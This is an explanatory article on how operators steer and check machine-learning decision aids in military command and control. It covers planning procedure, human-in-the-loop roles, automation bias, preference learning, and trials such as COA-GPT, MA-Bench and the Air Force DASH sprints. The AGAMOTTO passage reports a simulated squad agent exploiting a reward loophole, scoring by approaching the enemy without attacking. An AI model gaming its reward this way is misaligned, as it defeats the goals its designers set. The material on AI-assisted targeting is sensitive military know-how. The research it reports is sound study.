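# Human-centred machine learning in military command and control: how operators understand, steer and check models that guide decisions

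## What command and control is, and where a person can enter the loop

Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what a military force will do and making sure it does so. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines it as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, describes command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring what follows and influencing it through direction and feedback. The term also covers the people, processes and networks that do this work.

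A commander of any sizeable force works through a staff. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that no one person can keep track of changing intelligence, the condition of friendly units, the terrain and supplies while new decisions keep arising. Armies therefore divide the work among staff sections, each of which gives the commander a running estimate, a regularly updated judgement of its own part of the problem.

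Machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, now do part of this work. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, during the US war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational, after headquarters had used it in exercises (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026, *Strategy and AI, Part I*). Such software is called a decision-support system because it informs or recommends a decision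 that a person formally takes. Its operators are the people who work with its output, from junior analysts to the commander.

### One plan through a staff

Suppose a corps orders one of its divisions to seize a river crossing within three days. In the US Army, the division's staff would work through the military decision-making process, a seven-step procedure for developing and choosing between candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs). An older Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists the steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The procedure is slow to learn, and *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) notes that staffs do better in exercises when they have trained hard in it first.

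The commander begins with intent, meaning why the crossing matters and what the situation should look like once the division holds it. Meanwhile the staff collects facts about bridges, enemy positions and fuel. Models can already take over much of the collecting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the US Department of War, describes a programme launched in June 2026 that uses AI agents, which are models equipped with tools that pursue a goal over many steps. According to the department, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options within seconds. A person still has to state the purpose of the crossing, because those systems don't contain it.

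Planners then develop several courses of action (COAs), such as a direct assault at the main bridge and a quieter crossing upstream. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system built COAs in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their COAs were rated viable. Richards and Arrington caution that a single vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and that the trial lasted only two weeks. "Viable" is also a modest standard, meaning that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, not that a good commander would choose it. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

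To compare the candidate plans, a staff plays each one through against likely enemy reactions and scores the results. In 2024, McDowell and colleagues imagined software that would generate, analyse and compare plans at the same time, and attach to each an estimated chance of success and a measure of uncertainty. It was not a fielded product. Any such ranking depends heavily on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose the direct assault scores 8 out of 10 for speed and 4 for safety, and the upstream crossing scores 5 and 8. If speed counts for 70% of the total, the assault wins by 6.8 to 5.9. With equal weights, the upstream crossing wins by 6.5 to 6.0. Both calculations are correct, so choosing between the weightings is a military judgement.

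The commander now approves a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander decides, the staff writes the orders. Language models suit this step because much of it is drafting. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its internal AI platform for document-heavy planning and logistics. Before the operation starts, units also rehearse the plan and brief it back to their superiors. McDowell and colleagues argue that repetition and restatement, which can look wasteful, evolved in staff procedure because they give people under stress a shared understanding of the plan. They also say that attempts to add new technology often replace exactly these features.

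Once the division moves, the staff monitors the operation. Events unrelated to an enemy can also disrupt the plan. When an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010, US air mobility controllers rerouted more than 600 missions. The US Air Force gives staffs three questions for this phase: whether they are doing things right, doing the right things, and measuring the right things. A model can help with the first by comparing reports against the schedule and flagging a late unit. Terrill (2026) reported in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that the US Marine Corps added an AI tool for operational reporting to Maven in June 2026. The third question is harder to hand over to a model, because answering it requires judging whether the indicators on the screen were worth tracking.

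### Interactive machine learning, and what "human-centred" adds

Engineers usually build a model by gathering examples, choosing a numerical objective, training the model and handing it over when it is finished. Interactive machine learning keeps people involved in shaping the model. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, define it as methods by which people guide and adapt an algorithm's behaviour towards what they intend, for instance through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. A planning model might propose a route to a river, a staff officer might reject it because it crosses open ground, and the model would then revise the route for the officer to judge again.

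Such a correction may change only the plan on the screen, go into a text that the model receives with every later request, or become training data and alter the model for every headquarters that uses it. The phrase "interactive machine learning" dates from a 2003 paper by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen and is loosely defined. In *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2022) even count all machine learning as interactive, because people always supply the data, the objective, the labels or the code. On their account, systems differ in how tightly the people and the model are coupled, and in whether they interact before, during or after training.

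In human-centred machine learning, designers begin with the people who will use the system or live with its effects, and return to them when they evaluate it. Mathewson and Pilarski ask developers to consult these people before collecting any data, and to define success for them separately from the single number that the model optimises. They also recommend a premortem, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes. For the river crossing, a purely technical evaluation might count how many proposed plans satisfy the fuel limits, while a human-centred one would also test whether a tired planner can find out why the model dropped the upstream route. This takes time, which Mathewson and Pilarski give as one reason some developers skip it.

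### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system's proposal takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action.

Software that reroutes supply convoys could run in any of the three ways. It could suggest a new road and wait for the transport officer to approve it. It could send the new road to the drivers at once while the officer watches and can cancel. Or it could reroute them and leave the officer to learn of it from the log. An inattentive officer in the loop delays the convoy, while one on the loop lets it take the new road unchecked. Supervision on the loop therefore depends on the intervention window,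 the time between a problem becoming visible to the operator and its consequences.

Real arrangements do not always fit neatly into these classes. In a 2024 concept note, the UK government instead placed decisions on a continuum, from those people make alone to those machines make alone. In the middle, people supply context, goals and constraints, while machines process data and generate recommendations. Where a decision belongs depends on the time available, the quality of the information, the law, the risk and the level of trust. The same headquarters may therefore automate its weather updates but leave its attack plans to people.

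Officials and engineers also use "in the loop" more loosely, for almost any human contribution. In the case of the river crossing it could mean at least five things:

- An analyst chooses the data. If the archive of past crossings covers only summer operations, the model has little basis for planning one over ice.
- The commander states the goal, including how much speed is worth in losses.
- A planner edits the proposal, for example by forbidding a route through a village.
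- The commander approves the final plan.
- A watch officer stops the operation, or one part of it, when events go wrong.

McDowell and colleagues illustrate several of these roles with an invented soldier, Staff Sergeant Hill. Hill first compares battlefield images with the machine's interpretations of them, later checks that proposed plans fit the mission's intent, and finally adjusts plans by voice, by sketch or by marking a passage "fix that". Under the definition above, only the power to approve puts a human in the loop. But approval comes late, after other people's decisions about data and goals have already filtered the plans the commander can choose from. Knowing that "a human is in the loop" is therefore of little use without knowing which person and at which step.

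### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Public argument about military AI has centred on these weapons. Richards and Arrington observe that much of the change is taking place inside staff sections, several steps before a weapon is fired. Balis and O'Neill (2022) made a similar point earlier in *Trust in AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They wrote that AI in military decision-making frightens the public less than "killer robots" do but still presents key challenges.

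Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in who decides to attack, not in how far the software is from the fighting. The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which makes it decision support. The department also says the programme runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, so decision support can be very close to the use of force. The same ranked list of targets would be decision support if an officer had to approve each entry, and part of an autonomous weapon if it went straight to a launcher.

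The formal distinction doesn't settle how much the officer's approval contributes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the remarks Harper reported that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many people work on targets in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, but it gives an idea of how quickly people have to make judgements if human judgement is to play any part.

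### Trust, reliance and awareness

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system. The UK government borrows a definition from organisational research, "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Some scholars object to using the word for machines because machines have no motives and so cannot betray anyone. Balis and O'Neill avoid this objection by treating positive expectations of an artificial agent's behaviour as enough for trust, whatever its intentions. In this sense, an intelligence officer trusts a model if they expect it to identify vehicles correctly in drone footage.

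Reliance is whether the operator follows, checks or rejects a recommendation. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an officer who thinks poorly of the model may still pass on its identifications because nobody is free to look at the footage.

Calibration can refer to either the operator's trust or the model's confidence. *Trust calibration* means that a person trusts the system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. If the model does well in clear weather and badly in snow, a well-calibrated officer accepts its identifications on a clear day and inspects the images when it snows. *Confidence calibration* means that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 vehicles it labels "tank, 80%" should be tanks. Either kind can exist without the other, since operators may ignore well-calibrated percentages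 or learn when to doubt a model that displays none.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a planner might keep a bridge in the plan because the map software shows it intact, even though a patrol has just reported it destroyed, or never look for mines because no warning appeared. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that in command it "substitutes deference for judgement" and helps to erode the intuition that commanders develop through practice. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, also warns against uncritical reliance on AI but accepts that it can support and even emulate parts of operational planning.

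Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator may see on the display that a bridging unit has halted, realise that it has run out of fuel, and foresee that the assault force will reach the river with no way across. A dashboard can show that the unit has halted and still leave the operator unaware of the cause and the consequence. The U.S. Air Force's remedy is for airmen to train as part of human-machine teams, to build suitable levels of "understanding, trust, and skepticism".

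### Four views of the person's role

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what the person in the loop should do. Some want operators to steer the model so that its behaviour reflects what the staff knows and intends. Others would have machines generate plans and people choose among them. Those concerned with law and accountability want meaningful human control, which means informed and timely choices by people who can answer for them. They want this control built into the whole system, from design to use. Critics of all these arrangements argue that a person who approves a machine's recommendation often has very little control.

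## The case for letting operators steer the model

A staff officer who rejects a route because it crosses open ground has knowledge that the planning model lacked. People who favour steering want the system to keep that knowledge and use it next time. Madison and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, start from the premise that software can search large bodies of data and explore many outcomes, while people bring common sense, a feel for the task and the ability to resolve ethical dilemmas. A model that learned from its users would produce plans closer to the commander's intent and keep adjusting as the enemy, terrain or mission changed.

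McDowell and colleagues also argue that a system that learns from soldiers would retain some of their experience when they rotate to new posts. In one of their invented scenes, a unit runs into radio jamming much earlier than its plan predicted. In the review afterwards, the team updates the system's estimate of what the enemy can do. The team also finds, in the sensor data, that three abandoned cars had begun to emit a low-frequency signal two minutes before the jamming. Every later plan would take both into account. But McDowell and colleagues want trained leaders to control when the system adapts and from which inputs, because some interactions aren't worth learning from.

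The Navy's case is older and more practical. Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman (2020), in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback*, argue that conventional training suits companies with huge datasets better than defence. Armed forces have few labelled examples (data with the right answer attached), partly because they cannot crowdsource the labelling. Conditions also change from one region to the next. Analysts know their subject, but nobody should expect them to become data scientists. A model that learns from each correction analysts make during their normal work needs fewer examples at the start and can adapt to a new context within minutes.

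One example is GRAIT, a tool for tracing shorelines and other boundaries in aerial and satellite images. When a fully automatic tracer gets an outline wrong, repairing it can take longer than drawing a new one. GRAIT instead proposes a few points at a time. The analyst drags any wrong ones into place, and the model retrains at once before proposing the next few. It also estimates its own uncertainty and tries to limit each round to about two mistakes. In a small test on four sets of four images, starting with no training data, GRAIT placed 84% of points correctly. The test did not measure how much effort analysts saved.

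It also showed that the model could overfit, meaning that it tied itself too closely to earlier examples. In three images of Johnson Lake in Washington State, the shoreline lay in roughly the same place, but in the fourth the water had receded. An analyst could see this immediately, but the model misplaced the shoreline and underestimated its own uncertainty. Such a tool might propose ten points of which eight are wrong, and the analyst would be better off without it.

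Michael and colleagues therefore want the system to learn about the analyst as well as the lake. They describe three kinds of this "cognitive feedback". With self-reporting, the analyst presses a button to report that the workload is too heavy or too light. Implicit feedback comes from bodily measurements, such as heart rate or pupil width. Modelled feedback comes from a computer simulation of how a person would use the interface. Buttons are easy to build but add to the analyst's work. Measuring pupils takes none of the analyst's attention, but the signal is ambiguous because pupils widen with mental load, attention and decision-making. Self-reports in which the analyst gives a reason may be the most useful form for a planning staff. If the software can show that it relied on the shoreline's historic position, the analyst can reply that colour matters more, and the model can adjust that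 one assumption.

### What each kind of feedback changes

An operator's input, such as an officer's objection to open ground, may go into the prompt (the text sent with a request) or into a stored memory that the system adds to later prompts. It can also change the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, or the reward function, a formula that scores plans and that engineers can use to rank them or to train the model.

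Instructions are the simplest way to steer the model. A planner types "take control of the enemy asset", the system adds the sentence to the prompt, and the next plan reflects it. The model's weights do not change, so the instruction takes effect immediately and lasts only for that conversation unless the system saves it as a memory. Memories have a practical advantage over weights because an officer can read, correct or delete them.

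In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the model learns to imitate them. This usually changes the model's weights, although a short example can also go into the prompt. Demonstrations suit skills that are easier to show than describe, such as how a good squad leader moves through a village.

A correction changes something the model has already produced. McDowell and colleagues give the example "Approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen", which changes one plan through the prompt. If engineers later train the model on the rejected and corrected versions, the correction also changes the model's weights. It is hard to know how far a correction should reach. In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) studied how 20 data analysts would steer a film classifier by manipulating marks on a chart,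 and warned that moving a mark may not express the change the user has in mind. An officer who drags a convoy's route away from a village may want the model to avoid this village, every village, or this village until the market closes, and the new route looks the same on the map in all three cases.

Officers can rate a plan, for example as "bad" or 3 out of 10, and engineers fit a reward function to many such ratings. Ratings are quick to give, but a low one doesn't show which part of the plan was at fault, and one officer's 6 may be another's 8. Officers can avoid the problem of differing scales by choosing the better of two plans instead. These comparisons also shape the reward function, which changes the model's weights if engineers then use it to train the model. Human rankings of this sort helped to train ChatGPT.

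A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, whatever the plan's score. McDowell and colleagues give the example of staying 800 to 1,000 metres above mountain terrain. The constraint is hard only if a separate program checks every plan and rejects those that break it. If the rule appears only in the prompt, the model may not follow it.

Madison and colleagues want staff to switch between these channels as the situation demands, but list combining them as an unsolved problem. A system that receives a demonstration, two corrections and a low rating must infer a single intention from all of them, for a plan that may run over many days.

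### Learning from a choice between two plans

Comparisons deserve a closer look because the mathematics is short and shows both the appeal of learning from people and its main hazard. Suppose that the model scores each plan by multiplying its features by weights and adding the results:

r = (speed weight × speed) + (safety weight × safety)

Nobody tells the model the right weights. It has to infer them from the commander's choices, and preference learning does this with a formula for the probability that the commander prefers plan B to plan A:

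P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead for B gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, which allows for people sometimes choosing inconsistently.

Now let plan A have speed 3 and safety 1, and plan B speed 1 and safety 3. Both weights start at 0, so both plans score 0 and the probability of B is 0.50. The commander picks B. Training then moves the weights in the direction that makes this choice more probable. For this formula, the direction is (1 − P) multiplied by the difference between B's features and A's:

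- for speed, 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1
- for safety, 0.5 × (3 − 1) = +1

With a step size of 0.25, the speed weight becomes −0.25 and the safety weight 0.25. Plan A now scores −0.5 and plan B 0.5. The difference is one point, so the probability of B rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

The model predicts the commander better than before, but it now has a negative weight for speed. A third plan, C, with speed 3 and safety 3, is as safe as B and faster, so any commander would prefer it. Yet the model scores C at 0 and B at 0.5, which gives B a 62% chance of being preferred. The commander chose B for its safety, but B was also the slower plan in that pair, so the choice alone couldn't show which difference mattered.

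A stated reason would have prevented this. If the commander had added "because it is safer", the software could have updated only the safety weight and left the speed weight at 0. B and C would then have tied instead of the slower plan winning, although the probability of B over A would have risen only to 0.62. Requiring the speed weight to stay at or above 0 would have had the same effect. A constraint on the plans themselves, such as a minimum safety of 2, would have removed plan A before the commander saw it and left both weights unchanged.

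The right further comparison can also repair the damage. If the software next shows B and C, and the commander picks C, one more step of the same size raises the speed weight from −0.25 to about 0.06. Choosing which comparison to show next is called active learning, which Michael and colleagues list among the usual components of an interactive system. However, each extra comparison requires another decision from a busy commander, and a real reward function may depend on thousands of features that vary together, whereas this one had two.

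### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planner that a commander steers entirely through the prompt. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or on GPT-4 Vision when the input included a map image. The prompt contained instructions to act as a commander's assistant and brief excerpts from doctrine, such as the list of forms of manoeuvre. The user added the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. Within seconds the model returned a plan with a name, a short rationale and one command for each friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The software drew the plan on a map, the user commented in plain language, and the model wrote a new version.

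The test took place in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in opponent held fixed positions at the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

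Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with earlier systems that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points and adjusts its weights to score higher. The best of these started from a single human demonstration and trained on 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times.

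Even without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier AI systems, and the version with the map image roughly matched them. Feedback raised the average scores and made them less variable. The best version scored 3.4% below the human expert. Every version lost more friendly units than the systems it was compared with, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the expert and the reinforcement-learning agents could react throughout.

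The human feedback consisted of two fixed instructions. The first told both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent only the scout to the northern bridge and split the other ground units into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. The model carried out both. This is good evidence that a language model can turn a correction in plain words into a coherent new plan, and that a sound correction improves the result. It is much weaker evidence about how commanders would fare, because they would have to find their own corrections and some would be mistaken. The game is also nearly deterministic, so repeated runs of a plan add little information, and the effective sample is closer to five plans per version than to 50 runs. The feedback went only into the prompt, so COA-GPT learned nothing from it for the next mission.

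The scoring is also suspect. It deducted as many points for losing a friendly unit as it awarded for destroying an enemy unit, so an even exchange of losses left the score unchanged. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later test of language models in military decisions, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the fallacies of attrition, and argues that evaluators should examine the legal and ethical limits under which a model operates. A commander's correction can therefore look worthless because the score omits what the commander was trying to protect.

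### What has followed since 2024

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of newer models. It gave twenty models the documents that a staff would receive at the start of a crisis and asked for a mission analysis, the statement of the problem that precedes any plan. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in a single document and 33% for judgements that a planner has to infer. Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped, changing their scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief earns 1, and sometimes lowering them.

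Advocates of steering would expect an experienced officer to help with these gaps. In one scenario, set around Cuba, the task was to protect civilians, while a possible change of regime was to be kept separate and only planned for. A good brief had to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's hold on power. Claude Opus 5 listed the government's vulnerabilities but never made that connection. An officer could add it in a sentence, but would first have to notice that it was missing. About 60% of the models' failures were omissions, and a standing checklist in the system's memory would probably do more to prevent them than a staff that waits for errors to appear. The study doesn't show how much people would add, because the planners who graded the models' briefs wrote none of their own.

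Reinforcement learning has also returned, and a recent prototype gives a new reason to use demonstrations. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes the prototype, which comes from the US Army Cyber Institute and is intended for leaders of small units. It takes a plan from TAK, a map application that US forces use widely, and replays it in a simulator with realistic terrain. This works for a simple squad movement. A second function is meant to find better plans by itself. Corbett placed a squad of about ten soldiers in a simulated training village with an enemy squad of similar size, rewarded it for killing the enemy and penalised its losses. Small units often have only hours to plan, so training had to finish within six hours. It also had to run on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

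All five versions finished in under four hours, and none produced a successful attack. In four of them the squad killed nobody. Corbett's explanation is that training settled too early on a mediocre approach. The rewards may also help explain the failure. The squad earned 0.002 points for every step towards the enemy, and an attempt could last 5,000 steps, so drawing closer could earn up to 10 points, while destroying the enemy squad was worth about 9.5. The three versions with the highest scores averaged around 8 points and never killed an enemy soldier. Anyone who writes a reward function by hand has to anticipate such loopholes, which is a strong reason to let people show or tell the system what they want.

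Corbett's proposed remedy is to use the leader's own plan as a demonstration. One method would train a second model to distinguish the leader's moves from the machine's and reward the machine when the two look alike, but the machine would then copy the leader's faults too. The other method, which Corbett favours, copies an action more strongly the better it scores under the reward function, so the system could keep the good parts of the leader's plan and improve on the rest. Neither method has been tested yet. Both would let lieutenants steer the planner by making a plan, which they already do as part of their job.

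Other recent designs rely less on people. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates plans, tests them in demanding simulations and uses the measured results as feedback, so a simulator does part of the critic's job. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes automating planning from the first reading of the order to the recommendation. Commanders and staff would receive the predicted outcomes with explanations and could see which parts might need adjustment. People can still correct such systems, but only after the software has defined the problem.

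The Army laboratory itself has turned its attention to the organisation around the model. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, sketch OpsVision, an interface that would combine virtual and real surroundings and let staff move between individual work and shared discussion. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a headquarters needs. That expectation is in tension with the original argument, because a smaller headquarters may leave fewer experienced staff officers for the system to learn from.

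### Many users, broken links and little time

COA-GPT had one user, one level of command and an unbroken connection. Madison and colleagues describe the harder conditions in a real headquarters, and most of their research programme concerns them.

When a model learns from several users, its designers need a rule for whose feedback counts. Most existing methods learn from one person or treat the feedback of many as if it came from one. Suppose that half a staff prefers the fast plan A and the other half the safe plan B. The preference formula fits these choices best with a 0.50 probability of choosing either plan, which would describe an indifferent person, although nobody on the staff is indifferent. Such disagreement is normal among experts. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 points for MA-Bench, they split two against two on 26 of them. Madison and colleagues suggest giving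 more weight to people with relevant expertise or a record of good input. They also want the system to pass on critical information from a minority, since nine colleagues could otherwise outvote the one engineer who knows that the bridge cannot carry tanks.

The problem is harder with several echelons, or levels of command. A corps directs divisions, which direct brigades, which direct battalions, and people at every level would give feedback. According to Madison and colleagues, research on hierarchical learning typically covers only two levels, with feedback at just one of them. If a division commander tells the model to favour safety and a battalion commander tells it to rush across a ford, the system must decide whether the second instruction is a sensible local exception to the first or a breach of it.

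Armies expect an enemy to jam or cut their communications, so each headquarters may have to run its own copy of the system on incomplete information. McDowell and colleagues imagine that every copy would also estimate what the other units know and what they are therefore likely to do. In their example, a Major Mahomes has to choose between two good plans while under jamming. The more cautious plan is probably on every unit's screen. The more ambitious one depends on a distant battalion that is unlikely to have seen the same evidence. Mahomes chooses the ambitious plan only after another officer gets a short message through.

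This scheme is hard to combine with learning. Two identical copies can predict each other well, but after a week of learning from different commanders they will begin to differ, and they cannot share what they have learned while the links are down. Madison, McDowell and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, writing that systems which change through learning make it harder for a team to keep an accurate shared picture of its members. An army could let the copies learn only when they are connected, but they would then stop adapting when conditions were changing fastest.

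Planning time ranges from minutes to days. Under the US Army's one-third, two-thirds rule, commanders use a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates. If a division has 72 hours before a river crossing, it takes 24 and leaves 48. The brigade takes 16 of those, the battalion about 11 of the remaining 32, and a company about 7 of the last 21. A system that serves all of them has to adapt its questions to the time available. With a day, it could simulate dozens of plans and ask the staff for detailed criticism. With ten minutes, it might show two plans and ask for a choice. As the worked example showed, a model is most likely to learn the wrong thing from a bare choice, so operators are likely to teach it less well when time is short.

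### The forecast for 2040

In 2024, Madison and colleagues expected smaller applications of interactive machine learning to become more widespread within five years and advanced systems to appear by 2040. They also gave 2040 as the earliest likely date for troops to have the capability in the field, where power and computing are scarce. The 2025 paper's forecast was no more ambitious, with a series of steps over "perhaps decades".

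Deployment has moved much faster than that. Within two and a half years, US forces were using Maven on a large scale, and the Pentagon had added its planning chatbot and launched Agent Network. Corbett describes Thunderforge, another American project, as using language models to support planning for whole theatres of war. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's Claude has helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets inside Maven. The hardware forecast also looks dated, since AGAMOTTO trained its agents on a single off-the-shelf computer, though not in the field.

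Only part of the Army forecast for 2040 has come true. Operators can steer these systems through prompts, as COA-GPT's users could in 2024. The advanced system in the forecast would also learn from many people at several echelons, carry lessons from one mission to the next and keep working when communications fail. Public accounts of the fielded systems describe faster analysis, drafting and option-building, and Park and colleagues note that published evaluations of complete planning systems remain scarce. The 2040 date therefore looks far too late for capable planning software in headquarters. There is still too little public evidence to judge whether it is early or late for models that learn reliably from the staffs who use them.

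## The case for machines that propose and people who choose

Operators can also leave the model as it is and choose among its plans. The US Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team has built a research programme around this approach. During fighting, a battle manager matches aircraft, weapons and sensors to problems as they come up. The team wants software to produce many options for each problem within seconds, and people to judge them. The software doesn't have to learn what a commander wants, as long as somebody can recognise a good plan among the options.

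The team first mapped C2 decisions in its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which is a chart rather than a machine-learning model. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the chart divides C2 into 52 separate decisions. Battle management accounts for 13 of them. Three consecutive ones are whether an object should become a target, which weapon suits it, and how to build an operation around that weapon. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the chart, accepts that war has no mathematical solution. But Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* reports his objection that calling battle management an art stops a conversation to which science could contribute.

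Zall wants machines to do most of the computing, which would leave people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions, and expects a wide range of options to counteract human biases. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager who took part in one of the team's experiments, described such a bias in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When something needs investigating, Mucheberger immediately thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without risking a crew.

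Swedish defence researchers are applying a similar idea to ground combat. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) propose software that generates thousands of possible actions for a mechanised battalion and uses field manuals to estimate the outcome of each. The decision-maker receives revised plans as the fighting develops. The software therefore does much of the evaluation too, and the person chooses from the remaining options.

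### The argument from tempo

The team's main argument is that forces must decide faster than their adversary. In a war against a comparable power, battle managers would face more targets and data than they could process, and would receive several taskings (orders to deal with a particular problem) at once.

A good decision can come too late to matter. Suppose a missile launcher stops, fires and drives off after ten minutes. A crew that needs 16 minutes to plan a strike will miss it. Software that returns ten plans in eight seconds leaves more than nine minutes for checking them. If 20 such problems arrive in an hour, a crew that spends 16 minutes on each will deal with three or four while the others wait. The 16-minute and eight-second planning times come from one of the team's own experiments.

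Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, adds that early planning keeps options open. A bomber might attack from several directions, and each direction would need different support from tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and cyber units. Software can work out all these combinations while the situation develops, even though the force will carry out only a few.

In 2022, Air Force officials complained that industry's demonstrations rested on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management and could lead commanders to make bad decisions sooner, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*. Speed therefore helps only if the options are good and people can tell which ones are.

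The argument for speed also conflicts with Zall's hope of giving people more time to think, because a crew cannot use the same saved minutes both to act sooner and to deliberate longer. The argument is strongest for decisions that must be made within minutes. A division staff with a day to plan a river crossing gains little from having its first plan after eight seconds, so it would value the software more for the range of options it offers.

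### Three experiments in 2025

The team tested its idea in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each event covered one decision from the chart. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watched. The programmers wrote software to help with that decision and improved it using the battle managers' feedback. The battle managers then used the new tools in similar but not identical scenarios.

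The Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, in April 2025, dealt with working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to an object, from attack to rescue or resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that people working with the software tools took, on average, a seventh of the baseline time to make a decision. The software itself responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. The release gives neither the decision times nor the number of participants. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the runs with the tools came second.

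The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools that gave the battle manager a ranked list, often with reasons. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

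Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team, later gave reporters a more modest comparison. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, and people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. The wait for a set of plans was 120 times shorter. Ohlund put the gain in speed at sixteenfold. All these figures show that the software was much faster, but they differ on the size of the gain, and the Air Force has not published the measurements behind them.

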